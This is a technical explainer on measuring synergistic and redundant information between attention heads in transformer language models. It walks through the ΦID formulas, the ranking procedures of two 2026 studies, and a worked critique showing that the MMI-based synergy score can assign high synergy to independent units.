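# Synergistic and redundant information in transformer language models, and what ablating it shows

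## Transformer components and the three kinds of information

Synergy and redundancy are terms from information theory for two ways in which several variables can carry information about another one. Information is redundant if each of two sources carries it on its own, and synergistic if it is available only from both sources together. Neuroscientists have long used the distinction to describe how neurons and brain regions interact, and a few researchers have recently applied it to large language models.

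The central study so far is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, a preprint by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (January 2026). They scored the internal components of several language models by how synergistic or redundant their activity was, then disabled high-scoring components to see how much the models' output changed. It is still unclear whether synergy itself matters to how these models work, or whether the high-scoring components are important for some other reason. Answering this requires some knowledge of the components and how the score is calculated.

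### Inside a decoder-only transformer

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers or close relatives. They process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running representation that the model keeps for each position in the text. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, each of which computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

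A layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward part. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the update at position $t$ is

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \sum_h a_{h,t}, \qquad x'_t = \tilde{x}_t + f(\tilde{x}_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the stream before the layer, $a_{h,t}$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $f$ is the feed-forward network. The addition signs matter for what follows. Because every component only adds a term, an experimenter can delete one term and let the rest of the computation run on.

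Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for the current position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger the weight on its value. The weights sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by a final matrix. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head might bring the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. "Decoder-only" means a head can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. All the heads in a layer run in parallel, on every token.

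Unlike attention heads, the feed-forward network processes each position separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, many smaller networks, called *experts*, replace the single large feed-forward network. A router, a small learned function, scores the experts for each token and activates only a few, and the layer adds their weighted outputs to the stream. An expert therefore contributes nothing at tokens where the router doesn't select it, whereas a head always contributes something, even if its output is weak.

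After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. Generating a 100-token answer therefore produces 100 output vectors for each head, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use records of this length. They treat each head, or each expert in a mixture-of-experts model, as one unit and reduce its output to a single number per token. This gives every unit a time series that they can compare with those of other units.

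### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain an observer is about its value before seeing it:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

With the logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Mutual information is the amount by which a second variable reduces that uncertainty,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

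where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the observer knows $X$.

Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin toss and $X$ is a report of the result that is right nine times in ten. The observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about $Y$ before the report and about 0.47 bits after it, the entropy of a 90/10 split, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A report that is right half the time carries no information about $Y$. If the report is always wrong, it carries a full bit, because the observer can reverse it. Mutual information measures statistical dependence, and a high value does not mean that anything uses that dependence.

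### Copied bits and exclusive-or

With two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and one target $Y$, the joint mutual information $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ is the information that the two sources together provide about the target. This single number doesn't show how each source contributes. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting it into parts, a method now known as partial information decomposition (PID). The very small examples they used to introduce the parts are still useful.

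If both sources are copies of the target, either one alone determines it, and the information is *redundant*. If the first source is a copy and the second never changes, the information is *unique* to the first. An example of *synergy* is exclusive-or, the logical operation whose result is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. If the inputs are independent fair coin tosses, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the result, because the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing both determines the result.

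| System | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ | Where the bit goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources copy $Y$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| $X_1$ copies $Y$, $X_2$ is constant | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to $X_1$ |
| $Y$ is the exclusive-or of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give a more familiar example, depth perception from two eyes. Comparing the two eyes' images provides information about depth that neither image contains alone.

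### Three equations, four unknowns

Write $R$ for redundancy, $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the two unique parts and $S$ for synergy. What a source carries alone is its unique part plus whatever it shares with the other, and the four parts together make up the whole:

$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1;Y) &= R + U_1 \\ I(X_2;Y) &= R + U_2 \\ I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= R + U_1 + U_2 + S \end{aligned}$$

An experimenter can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the equations alone do not determine the four unknowns on the right. In the three toy systems, requiring that no part be negative is enough to determine them. For exclusive-or, the first two quantities on the left are zero, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ must all be zero and the whole bit must be synergy.

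Most systems are less tidy. One of Williams and Beer's own examples has a target with three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2. The first source is 1 only when the target is 2, and the second source is 1 only when the target is 1. Each source alone then carries about 0.92 bits about the target, and the two together carry all of its 1.58 bits. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

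$$S - R = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y) \approx -0.25.$$

The data determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the size of either. Raising the estimate of redundancy by 0.1 bits means raising the estimate of synergy by the same amount. Even if every part must be non-negative, synergy in this system could be anywhere from 0 to 0.67 bits. *On extractable shared information* (2017) makes the general point that Williams and Beer's basic axioms put only "crude bounds" on the parts.

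A fourth equation is therefore needed, and in practice it is a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer calculate how much each source reveals about each possible value of the target, keep the smaller amount for each value, and average over the values. In the example, the weaker source always narrows three possibilities to two, so the redundancy is $\log_2(3/2)$, or 0.58 bits. This leaves a third of a bit for each unique part and a third of a bit of synergy.

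A simpler rule is minimum mutual information, or MMI, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' individual informations:

$$R = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\, I(X_2;Y)\}.$$

For the same system, MMI gives a redundancy of 0.92 bits, no unique information, and a synergy of 0.67 bits. The synergy has doubled although the system is unchanged. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe MMI as a common choice and the standard one for variables with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. For other variables, they write, MMI may be inappropriate but still gives an upper bound on redundancy. Because synergy rises and falls with redundancy, MMI then also gives an upper bound on synergy. The language-model work uses MMI to compute its scores.

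Researchers disagreed early about how to define redundancy, and they still do. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy and proposed a replacement. Many other measures have followed. Riedl and Rosas report that some of the properties people want from such a measure are mutually incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose. Different measures often give similar answers on real data but sometimes give very different ones, so how much the choice matters in a given study is an empirical question. Strictly speaking, a claim that two heads interact synergistically is relative to the measure used.

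The data determine $S - R$, synergy minus redundancy, without a fourth equation. Neuroscientists used this difference as a measure of synergy, under the name interaction information. Williams and Beer objected that it conflates synergy with redundancy. They describe a system with half a bit of each, where the difference is zero, just as it is for a system with neither.

PID extends to any number of sources, but the number of parts grows too fast for a full decomposition of a language model, which has hundreds or thousands of heads, to be practical. Williams and Beer count more than $5 \times 10^{22}$ parts for a system of nine variables. Researchers therefore decompose pairs of units and average over the pairs, so they miss synergy among three or more units except where it also shows up in pairs.

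### Brain regions and small networks

The idea of looking for a synergistic region in a language model came from neuroscience. In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022) split the statistical interactions between regions of the human brain into synergistic and redundant parts. Redundant interactions predominated in sensory and motor processing, among regions with direct anatomical connections. Synergistic interactions were found in networks associated with complex cognition, and were most prevalent in the association cortices that have expanded most in human evolution. The human brain also relied more on synergy than the brains of other primates did. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* specifies that humans have a higher proportion of synergistic interactions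 than macaques, but about the same proportion of redundant ones.

This evidence is broad, since Luppi and colleagues also used maps of synaptic density and data on genes, but it is observational. Scans and gene data cannot by themselves establish the claim by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues that synergistic organisation in the brain is "causally linked to behavioural capabilities".

Artificial networks are easier to experiment on, and this work began before anyone studied language models. In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) followed small networks through training and found two phases. In a short first phase, the neurons learned redundant information about the target, and later they specialised, each learning information of its own.

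The closest forerunner of the language-model experiments is *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2024). The team trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, on one of two tasks: exclusive-or, or copying the first of two input bits and ignoring the second. These tasks are useful because exclusive-or is known to need both inputs and copying only one. For each neuron, the team averaged its synergy with every other neuron in its layer, using the next layer as the target. They then removed neurons one at a time, without retraining, by setting their outgoing activity to zero, starting with either the most or the least synergistic.

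Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage, and the difference was largest for exclusive-or. Proca and colleagues also trained some networks with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network cannot depend on any single one. Dropout made the hidden layers more redundant and the networks more robust. A copying network trained this way could lose more than half of its neurons, starting with the most synergistic, before it performed worse. Even with dropout, the performance of the exclusive-or networks fell quickly once their synergistic neurons began to be removed.

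That result comes from an intervention, over 20 networks per condition, and the team checked it with two definitions of redundancy and with layers twice as large. Its interpretation is less settled. Proca and colleagues give three possible reasons for the effect and leave distinguishing them to future work. Synergistic neurons may together encode more information than other neurons do individually. The network may need synergistic information to combine its inputs. Or this information may be easier to destroy, because damage to one neuron spoils what a whole group carries jointly.

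Another possible explanation is that many of the least synergistic neurons in these networks may have been idle. A neuron that never fires carries no information, so its synergy with every other neuron is zero and removing it has no effect. Removing a group with many idle neurons would therefore look harmless, whatever synergy contributes elsewhere. Comparing the two ends of the ranking cannot rule this out, but comparing neurons with similar activity and different synergy could.

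In the rest of the study, Proca and colleagues tested what makes synergy grow. In one experiment, they trained agents in a simulated arena, where the types of barrier around the agent encoded the input bits and the agent had to move forwards or backwards to find a reward. Synergy rose when the task changed from a two-bit exclusive-or to a three-bit version, although the agents never mastered the harder task. It did not rise when the researchers lengthened the platform, which created new tasks but gave the agents no further input to combine. In another experiment, networks with a simple memory learned pairs of decision tasks. When training alternated between two tasks that used different input channels, the networks had more synergy than when both tasks used the same channel. Networks trained on one task and then the other partly forgot the first and also had less synergy.

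In these small systems, measured synergy does track the need to combine inputs, which is the best reason to take it seriously in larger ones. But twenty neurons solving a logic gate are very different from a model that writes prose, where nobody knows beforehand which parts of the task require integration. The studies also share authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Pedro Mediano co-wrote the brain study, both studies of small networks and the 2026 preprint on language models, and Fernando Rosas and Andrea Luppi co-wrote all of these except the 2017 paper.

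### Maps and interventions

Localising information in a network means identifying the components that carry it. This is straightforward for unique information, which only one component carries. Redundant information can be found in any of several components. Synergistic information can't be assigned to a single component. In the exclusive-or example, neither source alone carries any information about the bit. Riedl and Rosas call synergistic representations "strictly de-localized" for this reason.

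Researchers can average a unit's synergy over all its partners and assign the average to that unit, as Proca and colleagues did for neurons. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do the same for heads and experts, using an extension of PID in which the target is the pair's own future activity. The average describes a unit's relations with other units, and a map of these averages shows in which layers the relations are mostly synergistic. The map depends on the choice of sources and target, so the same network may look different if it is decomposed over whole layers instead of pairs, or with respect to another target.

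Even a carefully drawn map of this kind is correlational. It is made by recording activity while the model runs, and it would look the same whether or not later layers used the information it identifies. An analyst can always calculate what two heads' outputs jointly predict, but whether any later component combines them cannot be determined from recordings alone. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues accept this, and describe their own maps as "purely observational" before they turn to intervention. They intervene by *ablation*, in which an experimenter removes a unit's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative value, and observes how the model's behaviour changes.

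## How a head's activity becomes a synergy score

Ablating heads in order of synergy requires a single number for each head. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compute it from recordings of the heads' activity while a model answers questions. They discard most of this activity and compare the rest across every pair of heads in the model.

### One number per token

The recordings come from 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, part-of-speech tagging, arithmetic, common sense, creative and abstract thinking, and social understanding. One prompt asks the model to correct "He go to school every day", and another asks it to describe a device for experiencing other people's dreams. The model generates a 100-token response to each. (The corrected sentence needs fewer than ten tokens, and the preprint doesn't explain what makes up the rest.)

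At every generated token each head produces a vector, the weighted sum of its values, and the team keeps only the vector's length:

$$a_i(t) = \Big\| \sum_{s} w_i(t,s)\, v_i(s) \Big\|_2$$

Here $v_i(s)$ is the value vector of head $i$ at position $s$, and $w_i(t,s)$ is the weight the head gives it at step $t$. The sum runs over all positions so far. The double bars stand for the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of a vector's squared entries.

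A head's activity is the norm of its output, so outputs of (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−3, −4) all give an activity of 5. The norm measures the output's strength but not its direction, and much of the information later layers can use from a head depends on direction. If a head switched from signalling a plural subject to signalling a singular one with an equally long vector, its recorded activity wouldn't change. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list this as a limitation, but say the norm is good enough for finding large-scale patterns.

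The formula also leaves out the head's final matrix, which is applied just before the result is added to the residual stream. This matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a head with a large recorded norm may still add little to the stream.

The team treated each generated token as one time step, although time in a transformer could also mean progress through the layers. When an early head influences a later one during the computation of a token, the cause and effect therefore fall in the same time step. Only the new token and the stored keys and values carry information to the next step.

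### Nine mutual informations

Take two heads, numbered 1 and 2. Their time-delayed mutual information, or TDMI, is the information that the pair's present activity provides about the pair's activity one step later:

$$\mathrm{TDMI} = I\big(a_1(t),\, a_2(t);\; a_1(t+1),\, a_2(t+1)\big).$$

PID can split the information that two sources carry about one target, but here there are two targets. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extends PID to this case. The extended method, integrated information decomposition (ΦID), classifies each piece of information by how the two units hold it now and how they hold it at the next step. There are four possibilities each time (redundant, unique to the first unit, unique to the second, synergistic), which makes sixteen combinations, called atoms. For example,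 information that both units hold now and at the next step belongs to the atom Red→Red, and information that only the first holds now and only the second holds at the next step belongs to Un₁→Un₂.

All sixteen are calculated from nine mutual informations. $I_{a\to b}$ is the information that $a$ provides now about $b$ at the next step, where $a$ and $b$ can each be unit 1, unit 2 or the pair, written 12. For example, $I_{1\to 2}$ is the information that the first head's current activity provides about the second head's next activity, and $I_{12\to 12}$ is the whole TDMI.

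### Sixteen atoms

Nine numbers cannot determine sixteen unknowns, so ΦID, like PID, needs a definition of redundancy. It has to be a *double redundancy function*, which covers both the present and the next step. The MMI version takes the smallest mutual information among the relevant alternatives. If the information is available from either unit now, the function takes the smaller of the two units' values, and if it is also recoverable from either unit afterwards, the function takes the smallest of all four. This gives a value for each position in the grid, with rows for the present and columns for the next step:

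| | Red | Un₁ | Un₂ | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | $\min\{I_{1\to1}, I_{1\to2}, I_{2\to1}, I_{2\to2}\}$ | $\min\{I_{1\to1}, I_{2\to1}\}$ | $\min\{I_{1\to2}, I_{2\to2}\}$ | $\min\{I_{1\to12}, I_{2\to12}\}$ |
| **Un₁** | $\min\{I_{1\to1}, I_{1\to2}\}$ | $I_{1\to1}$ | $I_{1\to2}$ | $I_{1\to12}$ |
| **Un₂** | $\min\{I_{2\to1}, I_{2\to2}\}$ | $I_{2\to1}$ | $I_{2\to2}$ | $I_{2\to12}$ |
| **Syn** | $\min\{I_{12\to1}, I_{12\to2}\}$ | $I_{12\to1}$ | $I_{12\to2}$ | $I_{12\to12}$ |

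These values are not yet the atoms, because they overlap. What the first unit reveals about its own future, $I_{1\to1}$, includes information that the second unit also has. The value in the bottom right corner, the TDMI, includes everything. *Möbius inversion* removes the overlaps. It relies on an ordering: redundant information is the easiest to get at, since either unit will do, unique information requires a particular unit, and synergistic information requires both. One atom lies below another if it is at least as easy to get at on both sides and easier on at least one. Each atom is then its grid value minus all the atoms below it:

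$$\pi(\alpha\to\beta) = I_\cap(\alpha\to\beta) - \sum_{(\alpha',\beta')\prec(\alpha,\beta)} \pi(\alpha'\to\beta'),$$

where $I_\cap$ is the grid value and $\prec$ means "lies below". The calculation starts at Red→Red, which has nothing below it, and ends at Syn→Syn, which has the other fifteen below it. The sixteen atoms always add up to the TDMI.

As an example of the subtraction, suppose two units each hold two bits. The first bit is identical in both units and stays the same from one step to the next. The second bits take new random values at each step, except that their exclusive-or stays the same. Over many runs with random starting values, either unit or the pair reveals the shared bit, so eight of the nine mutual informations are 1 bit. The ninth, $I_{12\to12}$, is 2 bits because it also includes the exclusive-or, which can be computed only from both units together. Fifteen grid values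 are therefore 1 and the last is 2. The Red→Red atom is 1 bit, which is the shared bit. Each of the next fourteen atoms is 0, because that bit has already been counted. Syn→Syn is 2 minus 1, or 1 bit, which is the exclusive-or.

Recordings from a model are messier. In the common-sense case where each unit predicts its own next value better than either unit predicts the other's, carrying out all the subtractions gives

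$$\begin{aligned}\pi(\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Syn}) = {}& I_{12\to12} - \max\{I_{12\to1}, I_{12\to2}\} - \max\{I_{1\to12}, I_{2\to12}\} \\ &+ I_{1\to1} + I_{2\to2} - \max\{I_{1\to2}, I_{2\to1}\}.\end{aligned}$$

This sum uses six estimates, while Red→Red uses only one. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) proved in *DIPHINE* that the imbalance is general. If no two of the mutual informations are equal, errors in four or six of them affect Syn→Syn, at least as many as affect any other atom, while Red→Red always depends on a single one. They also trained a neural-network estimator on 100,000 time points from simulated systems with known answers. Its average error was about 0.001 for Red→Red and between 0.018 and 0.036 for Syn→Syn.

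A 100-token response contains only 99 transitions between consecutive tokens. Fitting a simple Gaussian model takes much less data than training a neural network, so those error sizes don't apply to the language-model studies. The imbalance still applies, because it comes from the subtraction. Averaging over many prompts and partners should reduce random errors in the scores without removing any systematic ones.

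Galeano Muñoz and colleagues also note that atoms can be negative when ΦID uses MMI. A negative amount of information has no obvious interpretation, so it is safer to treat an atom as the result of a particular calculation than as an amount of information stored in the model.

### The two atoms that enter the score

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use two of the sixteen atoms. They measure synergy with Syn→Syn (persistent synergy) and redundancy with Red→Red (persistent redundancy). They took this choice from the brain study by Luppi and colleagues, and justify it by saying that these atoms capture interactions that last over time.

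Under this choice, a pair scores highly only if its units hold information jointly and continue to hold it jointly at the next step. This excludes some cases that a reader might expect a synergy score to include. For example, in one such pair, the first unit's next value is the exclusive-or of both units' present values, and the second unit's next value is random. Exclusive-or is the standard example of synergy, but here the information ends up in a single unit. ΦID assigns that information to Syn→Un₁, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe as downward causation, and the pair's persistent synergy is zero.

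In the language-model work, the target is the same two heads one token later. Proca and colleagues used the next layer as the target in their small networks, so a high score in one study does not imply a high score in the other.

### From pairs to ranks

A model with $N$ heads has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. With 34 layers of eight heads each, for instance, there are 272 heads and 36,856 pairs, or about 2.2 million combinations of pair and prompt when there are 60 prompts. The team averages each pair's persistent synergy and persistent redundancy over time and prompts. A head's synergy is then its average over all the pairs it belongs to,

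$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} S_{ij},$$

and its redundancy $R_i$ is the corresponding average of $R_{ij}$. Partners can come from any layer.

Next, the team ranks all the heads by synergy, ranks them again by redundancy, and subtracts the second rank from the first. The result is the synergy-redundancy rank. Four invented heads, A to D, are enough to show how it behaves. Their six pairs have these values, in hundredths of a bit:

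| | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent synergy | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Persistent redundancy | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Head A belongs to AB, AC and AD, so its synergy is (3 + 6 + 3)/3 = 4 and its redundancy is (1 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3. With rank 1 for the lowest value and rank 4 for the highest, the four heads come out as follows:

| Head | Synergy | Redundancy | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Synergy-redundancy rank | Synergy minus redundancy |
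|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | +2 | +4 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

B ranks first because it has the least redundancy of the four heads, even though C has 1.5 times as much synergy. Ablating heads from the top of this list therefore removes heads that combine relatively high synergy with relatively low redundancy, and some of them may have ordinary synergy.

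Head A has more synergy than redundancy but still gets a negative score, because the other heads have more synergy than it does. The ranks compare heads within one model and don't measure absolute amounts. The scores always sum to zero, so some heads will look redundant even in a model where every head has more synergy than redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe low-scoring heads as having "primarily redundant" interactions, but a low score only shows that a head is more redundant, relative to its synergy, than other heads in the same model.

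Ranking gives persistent synergy and persistent redundancy equal weight. Their typical sizes may differ greatly, and subtracting the raw values would let the more variable quantity dominate. But ranks discard how far apart two heads are, so a negligible gap in synergy can move a head as many places as a large one.

### Which redundancy formula?

The grid above uses MMI, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't print that rule in their methods section. They print Williams and Beer's formula:

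$$I_{\min}(Y;X_1,X_2) = \sum_y p(y)\min\{I(Y{=}y;X_1),\, I(Y{=}y;X_2)\}.$$

MMI averages over the target's values before it takes the minimum, not after, so it can never give less redundancy.

The team probably used MMI rather than the printed formula. Riedl and Rosas describe the method as ΦID "with MMI redundancy", and Rosas co-wrote both papers. Their paper treats the two formulas as separate measures, so they are unlikely to have mixed up the names. The preprint also cites the public ΦID code of Mediano and colleagues. The documentation for the Python version, Imperial MIND Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, lists MMI as the default redundancy measure and "gaussian" as the default type of calculation. The printed formula would also be awkward to apply here because it sums over discrete values of the target, while a norm is continuous, and it covers only one target, while ΦID needs a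 rule for two.

A mix-up in the text seems more likely than an unusual calculation, since some researchers also use the symbol $I_{\min}$ for MMI. The same section of the preprint also labels the copying of one unit's information to both units as Red→Unq, although its description matches Unq→Red. Still, the only evidence for MMI is a co-author's description and a software default. The preprint doesn't name the estimator or any options the team passed to the code, and the library handles both discrete and continuous data, according to Imperial MIND Lab's *Welcome to phyid's documentation!*.

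The estimator matters at least as much as the redundancy rule. If the data are Gaussian, the mutual information between two single numbers depends only on their correlation $\rho$:

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2).$$

A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 0.21 bits of mutual information, and one of 0.9 to 1.20 bits. All nine mutual informations for a pair of heads follow from the six correlations among four quantities, each head's activity at each of the two time steps. This calculation misses any dependence that leaves all the correlations unchanged, including the persistent exclusive-or in the two-bit system above.

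### The version by Zhang and colleagues

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier preprint and follows most of its procedure, with the same norm for each head, the same two atoms and the same averaging over pairs. It calls persistent synergy a "composition" score and persistent redundancy a "preservation" score. These names can mislead, because both atoms measure information that stays in the same form from one step to the next. "Composition" would better fit the exclusive-or pair whose result ends up in one unit, but that pair's composition score is zero.

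Zhang and colleagues report their settings more fully, which makes it possible to set the two procedures side by side:

| | Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 60 prompts in six categories | 10 questions from GSM8K |
| Length of response | 100 tokens | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| Time lag | One token | One token |
| Standardised series | Not stated | Yes |
| Estimator | Not stated | Gaussian |
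| Redundancy rule | Williams and Beer's formula in print, probably MMI in practice | MMI |
| Score for a head | Difference of ranks | Difference of raw values |

GSM8K is a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. Zhang and colleagues drew their ten questions at random from its test set and had each model answer by always choosing the most probable next token. Their sample is narrower than the 60 prompts, but each series can be much longer, which makes the estimates steadier. They exclude a pair only if it has fewer than five valid time steps. That safeguard is weak because five steps contain only four transitions, too few to estimate the correlations among four quantities properly, although a worked answer would normally be much longer.

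Standardising a series means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues do this so that the scores reflect patterns over time and not the absolute size of a head's activity. With a Gaussian estimator, standardising doesn't change the result, because shifting or rescaling a series leaves its correlations unchanged. If Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the default estimator, their scores also don't depend on the absolute size of a head's activity, whether or not they standardised the series.

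Subtracting raw values instead of ranks can change the order of the heads. Zhang and colleagues compute a head's orientation score by subtracting its average redundancy from its average synergy. In the four-head example, this reverses the top two heads, putting C ahead of B. A score of zero means equal amounts of the two atoms, and A, whose synergy-redundancy rank was negative, now counts as composition-oriented. But the atom that varies more between heads can dominate the ordering. In the example, synergy varies more, and the order by raw difference (C, B, A, D) is close to the order by synergy alone (C, B, D, A).

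If both versions find a similar pattern across the layers, the pattern doesn't depend on one set of prompts or on the use of ranks. But agreement couldn't reveal a problem in the methods the two studies share. Both reduce a head's output to its norm and use the same two atoms, and Zhang and colleagues ran a public implementation of ΦID with the settings that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues probably used.

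## What the score counts as synergy

Both language-model studies treat Syn→Syn as a measure of how far two heads hold information jointly. One can check this by applying the formulas to pairs of units so simple that the right answer is clear beforehand.

### Three pairs with known answers

In the *identical pair*, both units always have the same activity, which provides 1 bit about its own next value. In the *parity pair*, each unit takes a new random value of 0 or 1 at every step, but the exclusive-or of the two stays the same throughout a run (0 in half of the runs and 1 in the others). In the *independent pair*, each unit provides 1 bit about its own next value and is independent of the other unit. The identical pair should count as redundant, the parity pair as synergistic, and the independent pair as neither.

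An independent pair is easy to build from two Gaussian series of the form

$$a(t+1) = \varphi\, a(t) + \varepsilon(t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise. The correlation between consecutive values is $\varphi$, and a coefficient of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.866, makes the mutual information exactly 1 bit.

The nine mutual informations for each pair, and the two atoms that follow from them under MMI, are (in bits):

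| | Identical | Parity | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit about its own next value ($I_{1\to1}$, $I_{2\to2}$) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A unit about the other's next value ($I_{1\to2}$, $I_{2\to1}$) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A unit about the pair's next state ($I_{1\to12}$, $I_{2\to12}$) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The pair about one unit's next value ($I_{12\to1}$, $I_{12\to2}$) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The pair about the pair's next state ($I_{12\to12}$) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
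| **Persistent redundancy** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Persistent synergy** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Persistent redundancy is the smallest number in the first two rows, and persistent synergy is the six-term sum from the previous section. As expected, the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 for the identical pair and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 1 for the parity pair. But for the independent pair it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so two units that never interact get twice the persistent synergy of the parity pair, the textbook example of synergy.

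This is a calculation from the definitions, not a published finding, so it is worth doing in full. With rows for the present and columns for the next step, both in the order Red, Un₁, Un₂, Syn, the MMI grid for the independent pair (left) leads to these sixteen atoms (right):

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\\1&1&1&2\end{pmatrix}\;\Rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&1\\0&1&0&-1\\0&0&1&-1\\1&-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

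The grid value of Un₁→Syn, for example, is 1, but two of the atoms below it, Red→Syn and Un₁→Un₁, are 1 each, so Un₁→Syn is −1. The fifteen atoms below Syn→Syn add up to 0, so Syn→Syn is the full 2 bits.

The sixteen atoms are consistent with one another. They add up to the TDMI of 2 bits, and the right subsets add up to each of the other mutual informations. The transfer of information from one unit to the other is zero, because the 1 in Syn→Red cancels a −1 beside it. Keeping only Syn→Syn and Red→Red causes a problem, because it discards the four negative atoms that offset the atom whose value is 2.

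### Equal amounts, different content

The extra synergy comes from the MMI rule. Each unit provides 1 bit about the pair's next state, so MMI treats 1 bit as common to both, although the two bits are about different things. PID researchers call this the two-bit copy problem. If a target records two independent bits, and each source is one of those bits, a rule that compares only amounts gives 1 bit of redundancy between sources that share no information. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues print Williams and Beer's formula, but using it wouldn't have helped, because it also gives 1 bit in this case. In ΦID the false overlap appears twice, once among the sources (Red→Syn) and once among the targets (Syn→Red), and the subtraction then inflates Syn→Syn to compensate.

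MMI has a coherent interpretation. For a single target, its synergy equals $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ minus the larger of the two individual informations, which is what an observer gains by watching both units instead of the more informative one. Neither unit of the independent pair can predict the whole pair's future, so some synergy in this sense is reasonable, but this argument accounts for only 1 bit, not 2. The interpretation also doesn't fit the preprint's aim of distinguishing integration from "mere aggregation of independent signals", because the independent pair is such an aggregation. The problem remains even for Gaussian variables, for which MMI is the standard rule, since this pair can be Gaussian.

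The result isn't special to 1 bit. If two independent units provide $p_1$ and $p_2$ bits about their own next values, the same formulas give

$$\pi(\mathrm{Syn}\to\mathrm{Syn}) = 2\min(p_1,p_2), \qquad \pi(\mathrm{Red}\to\mathrm{Red}) = 0.$$

If every head in a model were independent of the others, all heads would have zero redundancy, and a head's average synergy would rise with its own predictability. The ranking would then order heads by how well their activity at one token predicts their activity at the next, except that the two most predictable heads would tie. Standardising the series, as Zhang and colleagues do, would not change this, because it does not affect predictability.

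Real heads are surely correlated, but correlation alone doesn't remove the effect. Suppose two Gaussian units again have a coefficient of 0.866 and don't influence each other, but are driven by correlated noise. With a noise correlation of 0.5, persistent synergy is 1.85 bits and persistent redundancy is 0.15 bits. With a noise correlation of 0.9, synergy falls to 1.33 bits and redundancy rises to 0.67 bits. The two atoms always add up to 2 bits in this family of systems, and synergy's share is larger when the units are less correlated.

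The same problem appears in a published test system. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested DIPHINE, their neural-network estimator, on a "decoupled" system of two series with coefficients 0.7 and 0.8 and a noise correlation of 0.3. They report the size of the estimator's errors but not the values of the atoms. Putting their coefficients into the MMI formulas gives a persistent synergy of about 0.93 bits, out of a TDMI of 1.23, and a persistent redundancy of only 0.03. DIPHINE reproduced Syn→Syn in this system to within a few hundredths, so better estimation does not remove the problem.

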